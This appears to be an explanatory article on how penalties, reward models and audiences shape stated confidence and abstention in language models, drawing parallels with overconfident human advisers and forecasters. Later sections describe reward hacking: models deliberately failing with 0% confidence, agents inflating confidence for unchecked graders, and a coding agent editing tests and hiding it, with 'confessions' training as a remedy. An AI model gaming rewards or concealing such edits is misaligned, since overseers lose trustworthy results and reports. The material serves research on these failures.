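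Penalizing wrong answers can change which model looks best. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, according to Kalai and colleagues' journal article. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

The same researchers trace models' guesses to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. When a fact follows no pattern and appears only once in the training text, as many birthdays do, a model that imitates the text well will produce plausible but false answers. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions,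 but developers have little reason to do this when tests score answers only as right or wrong.

This argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that models guess because of how tests are scored. GPT-5-mini's abstentions suggest that developers can resist the incentive. It would be better to check whether models behave differently when they are told about a penalty for wrong answers or trained with one.

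Telling models about a penalty for wrong answers has given mixed results. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and told them how much credit they would earn for abstaining. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering. It helped to have each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. But this lowered the models' scores on an ordinary accuracy test, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

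Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models responded even less to penalties on school mathematics, medical and science questions. They warned the models that the penalty for an error would be 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty and 10% errors, always answering loses about nine points per question. The two studies used different models, and the type of question may also matter, since a model may be better at detecting that it lacks an obscure fact than that its reasoning is wrong.

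### Training models with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed amount. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%.

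Larger penalties were riskier. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering about 90% of them. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything. Abstaining avoids losing points, but a model that never answers gets no reward that could teach it to answer again.

Each of these models had learned one fixed penalty. A user might prefer a single model that takes its threshold for answering from the instructions, so that it can guess at trivia but answer questions about drug doses only when confident. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, but their model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Wu and colleagues had also tried it, and the stated threshold had no effect on their model.

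He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the earlier failure by Wu and colleagues to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. In both cases the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

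He and colleagues removed the division, and shrank the rewards at high thresholds as training went on so that huge penalties wouldn't make it unstable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions, stating a different threshold each time. When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% of test questions to about 49%, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the threshold, but its accuracy fell short of the 90% requested. On a set of obscure factual questions, it did worse than it would have by never answering, so it still failed to recognise some gaps in its knowledge.

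Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with reinforcement learning. After training, their versions of Qwen3-14B answered far fewer trivia questions than the original model did when simply told the threshold, and got fewer of those answers wrong. But raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points. A version trained with a fixed penalty responded just as much to the higher threshold, so varying the penalty during training had apparently taught the model little about thresholds.

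Terven and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't explain their result. But they scaled their rewards so that a right answer always earned exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. When He and colleagues tested the same scaling, their model failed to distinguish thresholds. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, which may matter as much.

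They had better results when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy to decide which answers to show. They compared this with using the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, corrected on a separate set of questions. Averaged over the two thresholds, the second copy showed answers to 31% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% shown and 23% wrong using the original model's estimate. On a different set of factual questions, the second copy still scored below zero, so never answering, which scores zero, would have been better.

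When a grader marks right answers wrong, training that penalizes wrong answers makes models more cautious. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, chosen to include many doubtful cases, and found 40 right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Suppose the penalty is set so that a model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, an answer has to be about 95% likely to be right before giving it earns more reward on average than not answering. If the grader rejects 10% or more, a model trained to get the highest reward should never answer. This would be a serious problem for coding agents, because the tests used to grade them can reject many correct fixes.

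### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model may abstain often because of how its instructions are worded, not because it is following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with short factual questions on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right was below the threshold, along with the credit for abstaining.

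With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", and they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. Other changes in wording mattered more than the threshold too:

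| Instruction, with a 75% threshold unless noted | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| The rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| A paraphrase that lists the points for each outcome | 35% |
| A paraphrase that mentions no points | 10% |
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

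Models that already abstain on nine questions in ten have little room to abstain more. But Moon found almost the same lack of response in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line.

The models may fail to adjust to the threshold because they don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether the model would give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some models partly relied on their own assessment of the answer rather than the stated probability, so this test doesn't fully isolate the problem. Two larger models responded to the stated probabilities, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

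Training did not reliably fix this. Moon trained one model to abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but when the instructions also asked for a short reply, it answered more than 93%. The model from He and colleagues responded much more smoothly to new thresholds, and it would be useful to test whether this holds when someone rewords the request.

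These models were small and the questions were simple. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, and so did Koriat and Goldsmith's participants. But a high rate of abstention alone isn't evidence that a model responds to the stakes. To test that, an evaluator has to vary the threshold and the wording one at a time.

### What withheld answers cost

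Every penalty that prevents errors also makes a model withhold some right answers. Mohamadi and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems allow a rough estimate of this tradeoff. The last three columns show the score per 100 problems, each with a different number of points deducted per error.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 10 |
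|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | 54 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 69 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 55 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers led to abstentions that removed about five errors per 100 problems and only one right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 removed three or four more errors, but also about 25 more right answers. That increase is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

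The most cautious model's abstentions were reasonable. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, it declined 34 more problems and gave about 26 fewer right answers, so it would probably have got about three quarters of those problems right. A penalty of 10 sets the threshold for answering at 91%, and on average the declined problems fell well below that. The right threshold is for the user to decide, and will differ between a homework helper and a hospital.

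Moon's models withheld answers much less sensibly. They would have got about 47 of every 100 questions right if they had answered all of them. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, they answered about seven and got six right. Moon also tried a separate rule that showed an answer only if the model's corrected estimate of being right was above the threshold. This rule showed 46 answers, of which about 33 were right, and scored much higher. Correcting the estimates required questions with known answers, and when Moon corrected them on one set of questions and used them on a harder set, the rule did worse than the "I abstain" line.

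An abstention does less harm if someone else can take over the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each declined problem to a model trained with a smaller penalty, and continued until they reached a model that always answers. This sequence of models got 90% of the mathematics problems right, slightly more than the model trained without a penalty, using an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. But because the last model always answers, nearly all the remaining 10% were presumably wrong answers rather than abstentions. Keeping the benefit of caution would mean giving the hardest problems to a person or a better model, or leaving them unanswered.

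## Audiences that reward confidence

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Someone choosing between two financial advisers, or two chatbot replies, often doesn't know the right answer, so they can't penalise confident mistakes as an examiner can, and they may have little to judge by except how sure each one sounds. This gives speakers a reason to sound surer than they are, and some methods of training language models create a similar incentive.

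### Preferring the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many calls students believed each had got right.

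Suppose two advisers get the same seven calls out of ten right, but one says 70% every time and the other says 95%. A client who takes the numbers literally would do better with the first adviser, whose Brier score is 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the second (lower is better), even though the second sounds better informed.

The heuristic of trusting confident people often works, because people who know more usually feel surer. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is right, so they have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

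Some listeners are more sceptical. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a greater "need for cognition" (a taste for effortful thinking) favoured the overconfident adviser more strongly. The findings may conflict because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions.

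### Status and competition

Overconfidence can also raise a person's standing in a group. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, gave 242 MBA students a list of historical names, events and books, some of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had higher status in their project teams at the end of the term. This is a correlation, so some other trait could have produced both the claims and the status. The teams had little chance to find out how much each member knew.

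Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident even when each had a customer to themselves, and this helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, including when some advisers were better than others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a game from Moore's research in which people bought advice about other people's weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before paying, but not the advice itself. The more confident advisers sold more, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The trend toward more precise answers disappeared when buyers could only accept or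 refuse a single adviser's advice.

If four advisers are each 60% sure and buyers choose the most confident, one who claims 70% wins all the sales. The others then have to claim at least as much to win any back, and the claims can keep rising to 100%. The advisers then share the sales equally again, but buyers can no longer learn anything from their confidence. Because the sale takes place before anyone knows the answer, the advisers don't need the luck with outcomes that bold forecasters needed to win the contests discussed earlier.

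### When errors come to light

Confidence can backfire when listeners learn that a speaker was wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than that of a witness who had expressed doubt. Tenney and colleagues argue that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence to the contrary.

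Sah and colleagues tested when listeners use such evidence. In their first study, 184 people guessed ten strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could revise each guess after hearing from an adviser. The researchers wrote the advice, but participants believed it came from someone who had seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong, with an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and at the end they rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, included a group that also received free feedback.

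| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Listeners cared most about accuracy and were fairly tolerant of underconfidence. In both studies, they gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, as Tenney and colleagues would predict. Calibration alone doesn't explain the ratings, because an adviser who is always right but only 30% sure is also badly calibrated, yet listeners rated such advisers far above those who were unsure and wrong. In the second study, the ratings of these underconfident advisers did not differ significantly from those of advisers who were right and confident.

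The other participants in the second study either got no feedback on their adviser or could buy it for one lottery ticket before each photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets. The next table shows how far people moved from their own guess towards the adviser's, where 100% means they adopted the advice completely.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
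| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence had no significant effect. When feedback was missing or cost something, confidence significantly affected how far people moved toward the advice, but accuracy did not.

People without feedback gave confident, accurate advisers a lower credibility rating (3.54) than people who had seen that the advice was right (4.41), but both groups followed the advice equally closely. Asking people how much they trust an adviser, or a chatbot, may therefore understate how much they rely on it.

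#### How much checking would deter a bluff?

These results largely reconcile the two sides. Exaggerated confidence helps the speaker when listeners can't check it or would have to pay to do so, and it tends to backfire when they learn the truth for free. But people check confident advisers less, even though that is where checking matters most. When feedback was for sale, participants bought it for 13% of photographs if their adviser was confident and 32% if their adviser was unsure.

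A speaker who exaggerates gains on average as long as:

gain from sounding sure > chance of a check × chance of being wrong × cost of exposure

Suppose an adviser is wrong 30% of the time, and clients check 13% of confident claims. They will expose fewer than 4% of the adviser's claims, so the loss from each exposure would have to be about 26 times the gain from a bluff to make bluffing unprofitable. The 13% comes from a game with small prizes, so this is only an illustration of how occasional checking can fail to deter exaggeration.

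Real errors are also harder to interpret than those in the experiment. A well-calibrated adviser who says 95% would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts, so Sah and colleagues' participants had overwhelming evidence against their confident, inaccurate advisers. A more typical overconfident adviser might say 95% and be right 80% of the time. A client who checked five of this adviser's claims would find no errors about a third of the time, and a client who checked five of a well-calibrated adviser's 95% claims would find at least one error about 23% of the time. Clients would need a long record to tell the two advisers apart, and few keep one.

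### Why status can survive exposure

People don't always think less of someone whose overconfidence is exposed. In three studies, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, tested how group members reacted when they learned how good an overconfident colleague really was at the task. The group members did not react negatively and still viewed the colleague positively.

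The way people express confidence may explain why this seems to contradict the results on witnesses and advisers. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner. Both kinds of confidence helped at first. Once listeners learned how the speakers had performed, they judged those who had made overconfident claims more harshly than cautious speakers, but they still preferred those who had only acted confident to the cautious ones. A confident manner is easier to disown than a claim, because the speaker never said anything that turned out to be false.

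Sah and colleagues' advisers were at the opposite extreme, since participants knew nothing about them except a weight and a percentage. A language model can express either kind of confidence. If a coding agent says it is 90% sure of each repair, a developer can compare that number with the results. If the agent instead describes its work in a fluent, assured tone without giving a number, it may influence the developer just as much, but the developer has nothing definite to score.

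### Do speakers believe their own claims?

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether people who exaggerate know that they are doing it or have convinced themselves first. In two experiments with 688 people, participants completed a difficult mental task, and half then learned that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, the researchers privately asked everyone how well they thought they had done. The participants who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident. Since the people they would have to persuade could not see these answers, the prospect of an audience had apparently changed what the participants believed.

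The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback on their performance, which raised some people's confidence by chance. Those people were then more persuasive, so believing an exaggeration seems to make it easier to convince others of it.

Van Zant (2021) emphasises deliberate exaggeration instead, and compares advisers with people who make judgments in private to see whether the advisers inflate their confidence on purpose. Both processes could operate, even in the same person, but they call for different remedies. If an adviser privately has a better estimate, a confidential report graded with a proper scoring rule might recover it. If the adviser has come to believe the exaggeration, there may be no better estimate to recover, and only a record of results can correct the adviser's belief.

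### Rain forecasts for an audience

Commercial weather forecasts show how an audience can lead forecasters to misstate a probability even when they know better. The US National Weather Service's rain forecasts are well calibrated, but Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that commercial forecasts tended to overstate the chance of rain, which forecasters call a wet bias. Bickel and Kim had found that The Weather Channel overstated low chances of rain. In the records Silver draws on, which Eric Floehr began collecting in 2002, it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel said 20%.

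The Weather Channel admitted to deliberately exaggerating low probabilities of rain, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Silver quotes its Dr Rose as saying that with "zero bias in precipitation, we are in trouble". On 100 days with a 5% chance of rain, it will rain on about five. Viewers who hear "5%" as "no rain" will feel misled on those five days, but if the forecast is exaggerated, few will complain about carrying an umbrella on the other 95.

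Forecasting a 20% chance of rain when the true chance is 5% raises the average Brier penalty from 0.0475 to 0.07. The higher forecast may still give a casual viewer a better idea of whether to take an umbrella. But a builder who takes the number literally, and cancels work whenever the chance of rain reaches 20%, will lose many dry days.

The wet bias also shows that audiences don't always reward certainty. Forecasters say 20% instead of 5% because viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, even though the higher number makes them sound less sure that the day will be dry. Some local television stations seem to have exaggerated in a different way. It rained on only about 70% of the days when their forecasters said rain was certain, and on about 10% of the days when they said there was no chance of it. That looks more like a preference for definite answers, though less skilful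 forecasting could also contribute.

### How preference training rewards confident wording

Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new replies by how much people would probably like them. These scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people prefer confident replies without checking them, the reward model can learn to score such replies higher, and the chatbot can learn to produce them.

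Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the records of people's choices that developers use for this training and found a bias against replies that expressed uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to replies and found that reward models tended to favour high confidence regardless of how good the reply was.

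Even a small preference of this kind can distort a reward that is otherwise honest. Suppose developers combine a Brier penalty with a reward model that adds b points for each unit of stated confidence q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is:

bq − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p + b/2. If b is 0.2, the best report is 10 percentage points too high, so a model with a 70% chance of being right scores best by reporting 80%. When the true chance is 90% or more, the best report is 100%, so readers can't tell a fairly safe answer from a certain one. Without the Brier penalty, the best report is always 100%.

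Leng and colleagues tried two remedies on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One trained the reward model to favour high confidence on replies people had preferred and low confidence on those they had rejected. The other adjusted the reward according to whether a reply scored above or below the recent average. Both reduced calibration error without much effect on the models' other abilities. But both rely on people's preferences or the reward model's scores to decide which replies deserve confidence. If people prefer a plausible falsehood, these methods will reward the model for being confident in it.

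Training might change only how a model words its answers, or it might also change the probabilities behind them. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth's fine-tuning experiment gives some support to the idea that only the wording changes, since GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence stayed near 90% while the agreement among its answers was informative about whether they were correct. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the probabilities can get worse too. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the calibration error of GPT-4's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after further training. That further training included more than preference learning, so the comparison doesn't show which part caused the increase.

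### What users hear

A model may also have useful information about its accuracy that doesn't reach the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did.

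Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This may be another case where people accept an assured manner in place of evidence. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

This result is more encouraging than the wet bias might suggest, because it means honest wording can help even ordinary readers. But users may still rate a reply that expresses doubt lower than a confident one, even when the doubt helps them. A developer who trains a model on those ratings could then remove the helpful wording.

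These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can easily repeat Leng and colleagues' test on a current reward model by changing only the stated confidence in a reply and checking whether the score changes in the same direction for right and wrong answers.

### Graders that never check

A grader behaves like a trusting audience when its score depends on how confident an answer sounds but not on whether the answer is right. Human raters can do this when they are short of time, because looking up a fact or running code takes effort, much as Sah and colleagues' participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. A second language model that reads an answer without testing it has a similar weakness. For example, a tidy but faulty patch misled Kaddour and colleagues' assessor.

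| Grader | Checks whether the answer is right? | Does stated confidence affect the score? | Confidence that earns the most reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried rater, or a reward model trained on such ratings | Rarely or never | Yes | As high as possible |
| Tests that only pass or fail the work | Yes | No | Any level earns the same |
| Tests with a Brier penalty | Yes | Yes | The chance of passing the tests |

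A grader that checks only some answers can still reward confidence, as a trusting audience does. Suppose a coding agent reports being 95% sure of 80 of its 100 repairs, but only 64 of those 80 work. A reviewer with little time might sensibly check only the other 20, and so miss all 16 failures among the first 80. If developers trained the agent on those reviews and counted unchecked repairs as successes, it could earn the highest reward by marking every repair as certain. Checking a random sample at every level of confidence would prevent this, though the reviewer would spend some time on repairs that probably work.

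## Where training people and training models differ

Unlike a weather forecaster, a coding agent can affect the outcome it predicts, for example by making its own repair fail. If developers reward the agent for predicting its results accurately, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to fail on purpose and predict failure. Moore and Healy's students could have done the same but had little incentive to. Whether a model does it depends largely on how developers combine the reward for doing the task with the reward for predicting the result.

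### When failing on purpose pays

Damani and colleagues gave their model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and multiplies the penalty by k:

reward = correctness − k × (confidence − correctness)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is still p, and the average penalty is then k × p(1 − p). An honest attempt therefore has this expected reward:

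p − kp(1 − p)

The model could instead give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. It would get no credit for correctness and no penalty, so its reward would be 0.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |

When the penalty has weight k = 1, an attempt with chance p of success has an expected reward of p², so trying is always better than failing deliberately. With k = 2, trying is better only when the chance of success is above 50%. In general the chance has to be above 1 − 1/k, which is 75% if the developer quadruples the penalty (k = 4). If the developer drops the reward for correctness and keeps only the penalty, no attempt can do better than deliberate failure.

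Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They prove which rewards are safe from it when every answer is simply right or wrong. Their result comes down to two conditions:

1. Whatever the chance of success, reporting it honestly earns the best expected reward.
2. At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

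The second condition covers only one level of confidence, but the first extends it to all the others. Under a proper rule, raising the stated confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one, so the gap between the two rewards never narrows as confidence rises. For an honest model, that gap is also the rate at which expected reward changes as its chance of success improves. If the gap isn't negative at zero confidence, getting better at the task never lowers the model's expected reward. With a Brier penalty multiplied by k, the gap at zero is 1 − k, so this holds only if k is 1 or less.

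Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exams with stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers, every safe reward is a weighted mix of such exams. A model that reports 70% is in effect answering on every exam with a threshold below 70% and leaving the rest blank. Damani and colleagues' reward gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so the exams with small penalties for wrong answers count most.

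### Where models gave up

Tan and colleagues trained three small open-weight models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA. For the modified version of HotpotQA, the researchers removed two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked information needed to answer them.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard |
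|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 39% | 66% | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (k = 1) | 31% | 38% | 65% | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty (k = 2) | 32% | 0% | 65% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 27% | 0% | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty made the model give up completely on DeepMath at every difficulty level. On the modified HotpotQA it gave up selectively, losing about 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues show three hand-picked examples from the last step of training. In one, the model named the same company in all eight attempts, with 60% or 70% confidence, and in another it replied "Unknown" or something similar every time, with 0% confidence.

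The theory doesn't fully predict where this happens. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only a third of the time, yet doubling the penalty barely affected its accuracy. This may be because that average includes many problems the model almost always or almost never solves. When k is 2, giving up helps most at a 25% chance of success, where it raises the expected score by 0.125 points. At 2%, it raises the score by only 0.02 points, and the model would lose few right answers by giving up. Nobody has tested this explanation.

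The results also varied between models. The doubled penalty lowered accuracy on the modified HotpotQA in all three, but Qwen3-4B did not give up on DeepMath. The logarithmic penalty led to hacking in both Qwen models but not in Gemma 4 E2B. An unsafe reward creates an incentive to exploit it, but models don't always learn to do so during training.

#### Better scores from a worse model

Hacking can be hard to notice because it improves some of the usual measures of confidence. These are the results for Gemma on the modified HotpotQA:

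| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.8% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (k = 1) | 41.9% | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty (k = 2) | 29.8% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0.003 | undefined | 0.05 |

A developer who chose by Brier score would pick the model that never answers correctly. The model with the doubled penalty had by far the best AUROC, because many of its wrong answers were "Unknown" and so were easy to distinguish from right ones. The problem is visible in its accuracy here, but in a longer training run, overall accuracy might still rise while the model answered "Unknown" to its hardest questions.

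Most of the hacking took the form of answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence, which is a kind of abstention and not always bad. Doubling the Brier penalty has much the same effect as an exam that takes off 1 point for an error, since both make it worthwhile to skip any question with less than a 50% chance of a correct answer. A developer who wanted that threshold might be satisfied, but one who wanted only better calibration would have set it by accident. A coding agent would then have a reason to submit a broken repair, honestly marked 0%, for a job it had a 40% chance of doing properly.

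#### Rewards that resisted hacking

The standard Brier penalty and most of the other safe rewards largely preserved accuracy. Tan and colleagues also made a logarithmic penalty safe in practice by reducing its weight to about 0.19 and limiting confidence to between 0.5% and 99.5%. Safe rewards still differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more, and the trained models mostly leaned toward whichever their reward penalized less.

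One reward did badly even though a model never gains by answering wrongly under it. It gives c for a right answer stated with confidence c, and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. On medium DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B got only 23% right with this reward, compared with 39% when it was rewarded for correctness alone. At low confidence, the reward offers only about half as much for being right as Damani and colleagues' reward does. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.11 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.2 more under theirs.

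Even Damani and colleagues' reward, which is safe from deliberate failure, may do too little to encourage a model to try hard questions. Before training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA. Rewarding correctness alone cut this to 6%, while adding the standard Brier penalty left it at 25%, with accuracy about two points lower. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model has little to gain from finding the right answer where it expects to fail.

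### Changing the report without changing the judgment

The students in Stone and Opel's study learned to give less extreme probabilities without getting better at telling which of their answers were right. Training can likewise change the confidence a model reports without improving its ability to detect errors.

In a few of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled at about 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. In one example, the model correctly named a production company, explained that the answer came directly from a source, and then reported a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers think it was treating the scale as 0 to 10. Training could have reinforced this mistake, because reporting 10% gives a lower Brier penalty than reporting 95% whenever the success rate is below 52.5%. Once the model reports 10 on every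 attempt, the algorithm has no better report to compare it with and reinforce. Most repeat runs avoided the problem. A person who misread the scale would probably need only one correction.

A reward can also teach a model to report how consistent its answers are instead of how likely they are to be correct. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each question ten times. It earned a confidence reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed with it, and "unsure" otherwise. A model could earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and marking it "sure", so An and Xu added a reward for correctness. Right answers then earn a higher reward, but when most attempts agree on a wrong answer, "sure" still earns more than "unsure".

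Models can give better self-reports without looking inward. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether models can say, for example, if changing a prompt would change their answer. In one case, two models said a change would make no difference, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622. Training improved the reports. After testing whether the improvement transferred between models, the researchers interpreted it as better prediction of behaviour rather than direct evidence that the models had gained special access to the causes of their answers.

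Separating judgment from report should be easier in models than in people. Even a private estimate from a person is still a report. With a model, researchers can also measure how often its answers to the same question agree, or train a probe on its internal activity, and then check whether its stated confidence leaves out useful information.

### Training models to confess

A model may also fail to report that it broke a rule, even when it can recognize that it did. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a method called "confessions", which trains models to report such violations. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reports that OpenAI described it as a proof of concept.

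According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to make it scheme, hack or ignore instructions. After the model answered, a second prompt asked it to report all its explicit and implicit instructions and analyse whether it had followed them. OpenAI scored this report only for honesty. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, adds that in part of the training OpenAI rewarded the model's answer itself for qualities such as correctness, style and safety.

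Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the tests to make them pass. The task is worth 1 point, and an honest report is worth 0.3.

| | Agent hides the edit | Agent confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A confession cancels the task reward | 1 | 0.3 |
| The two rewards are separate | 1 | 1.3 |

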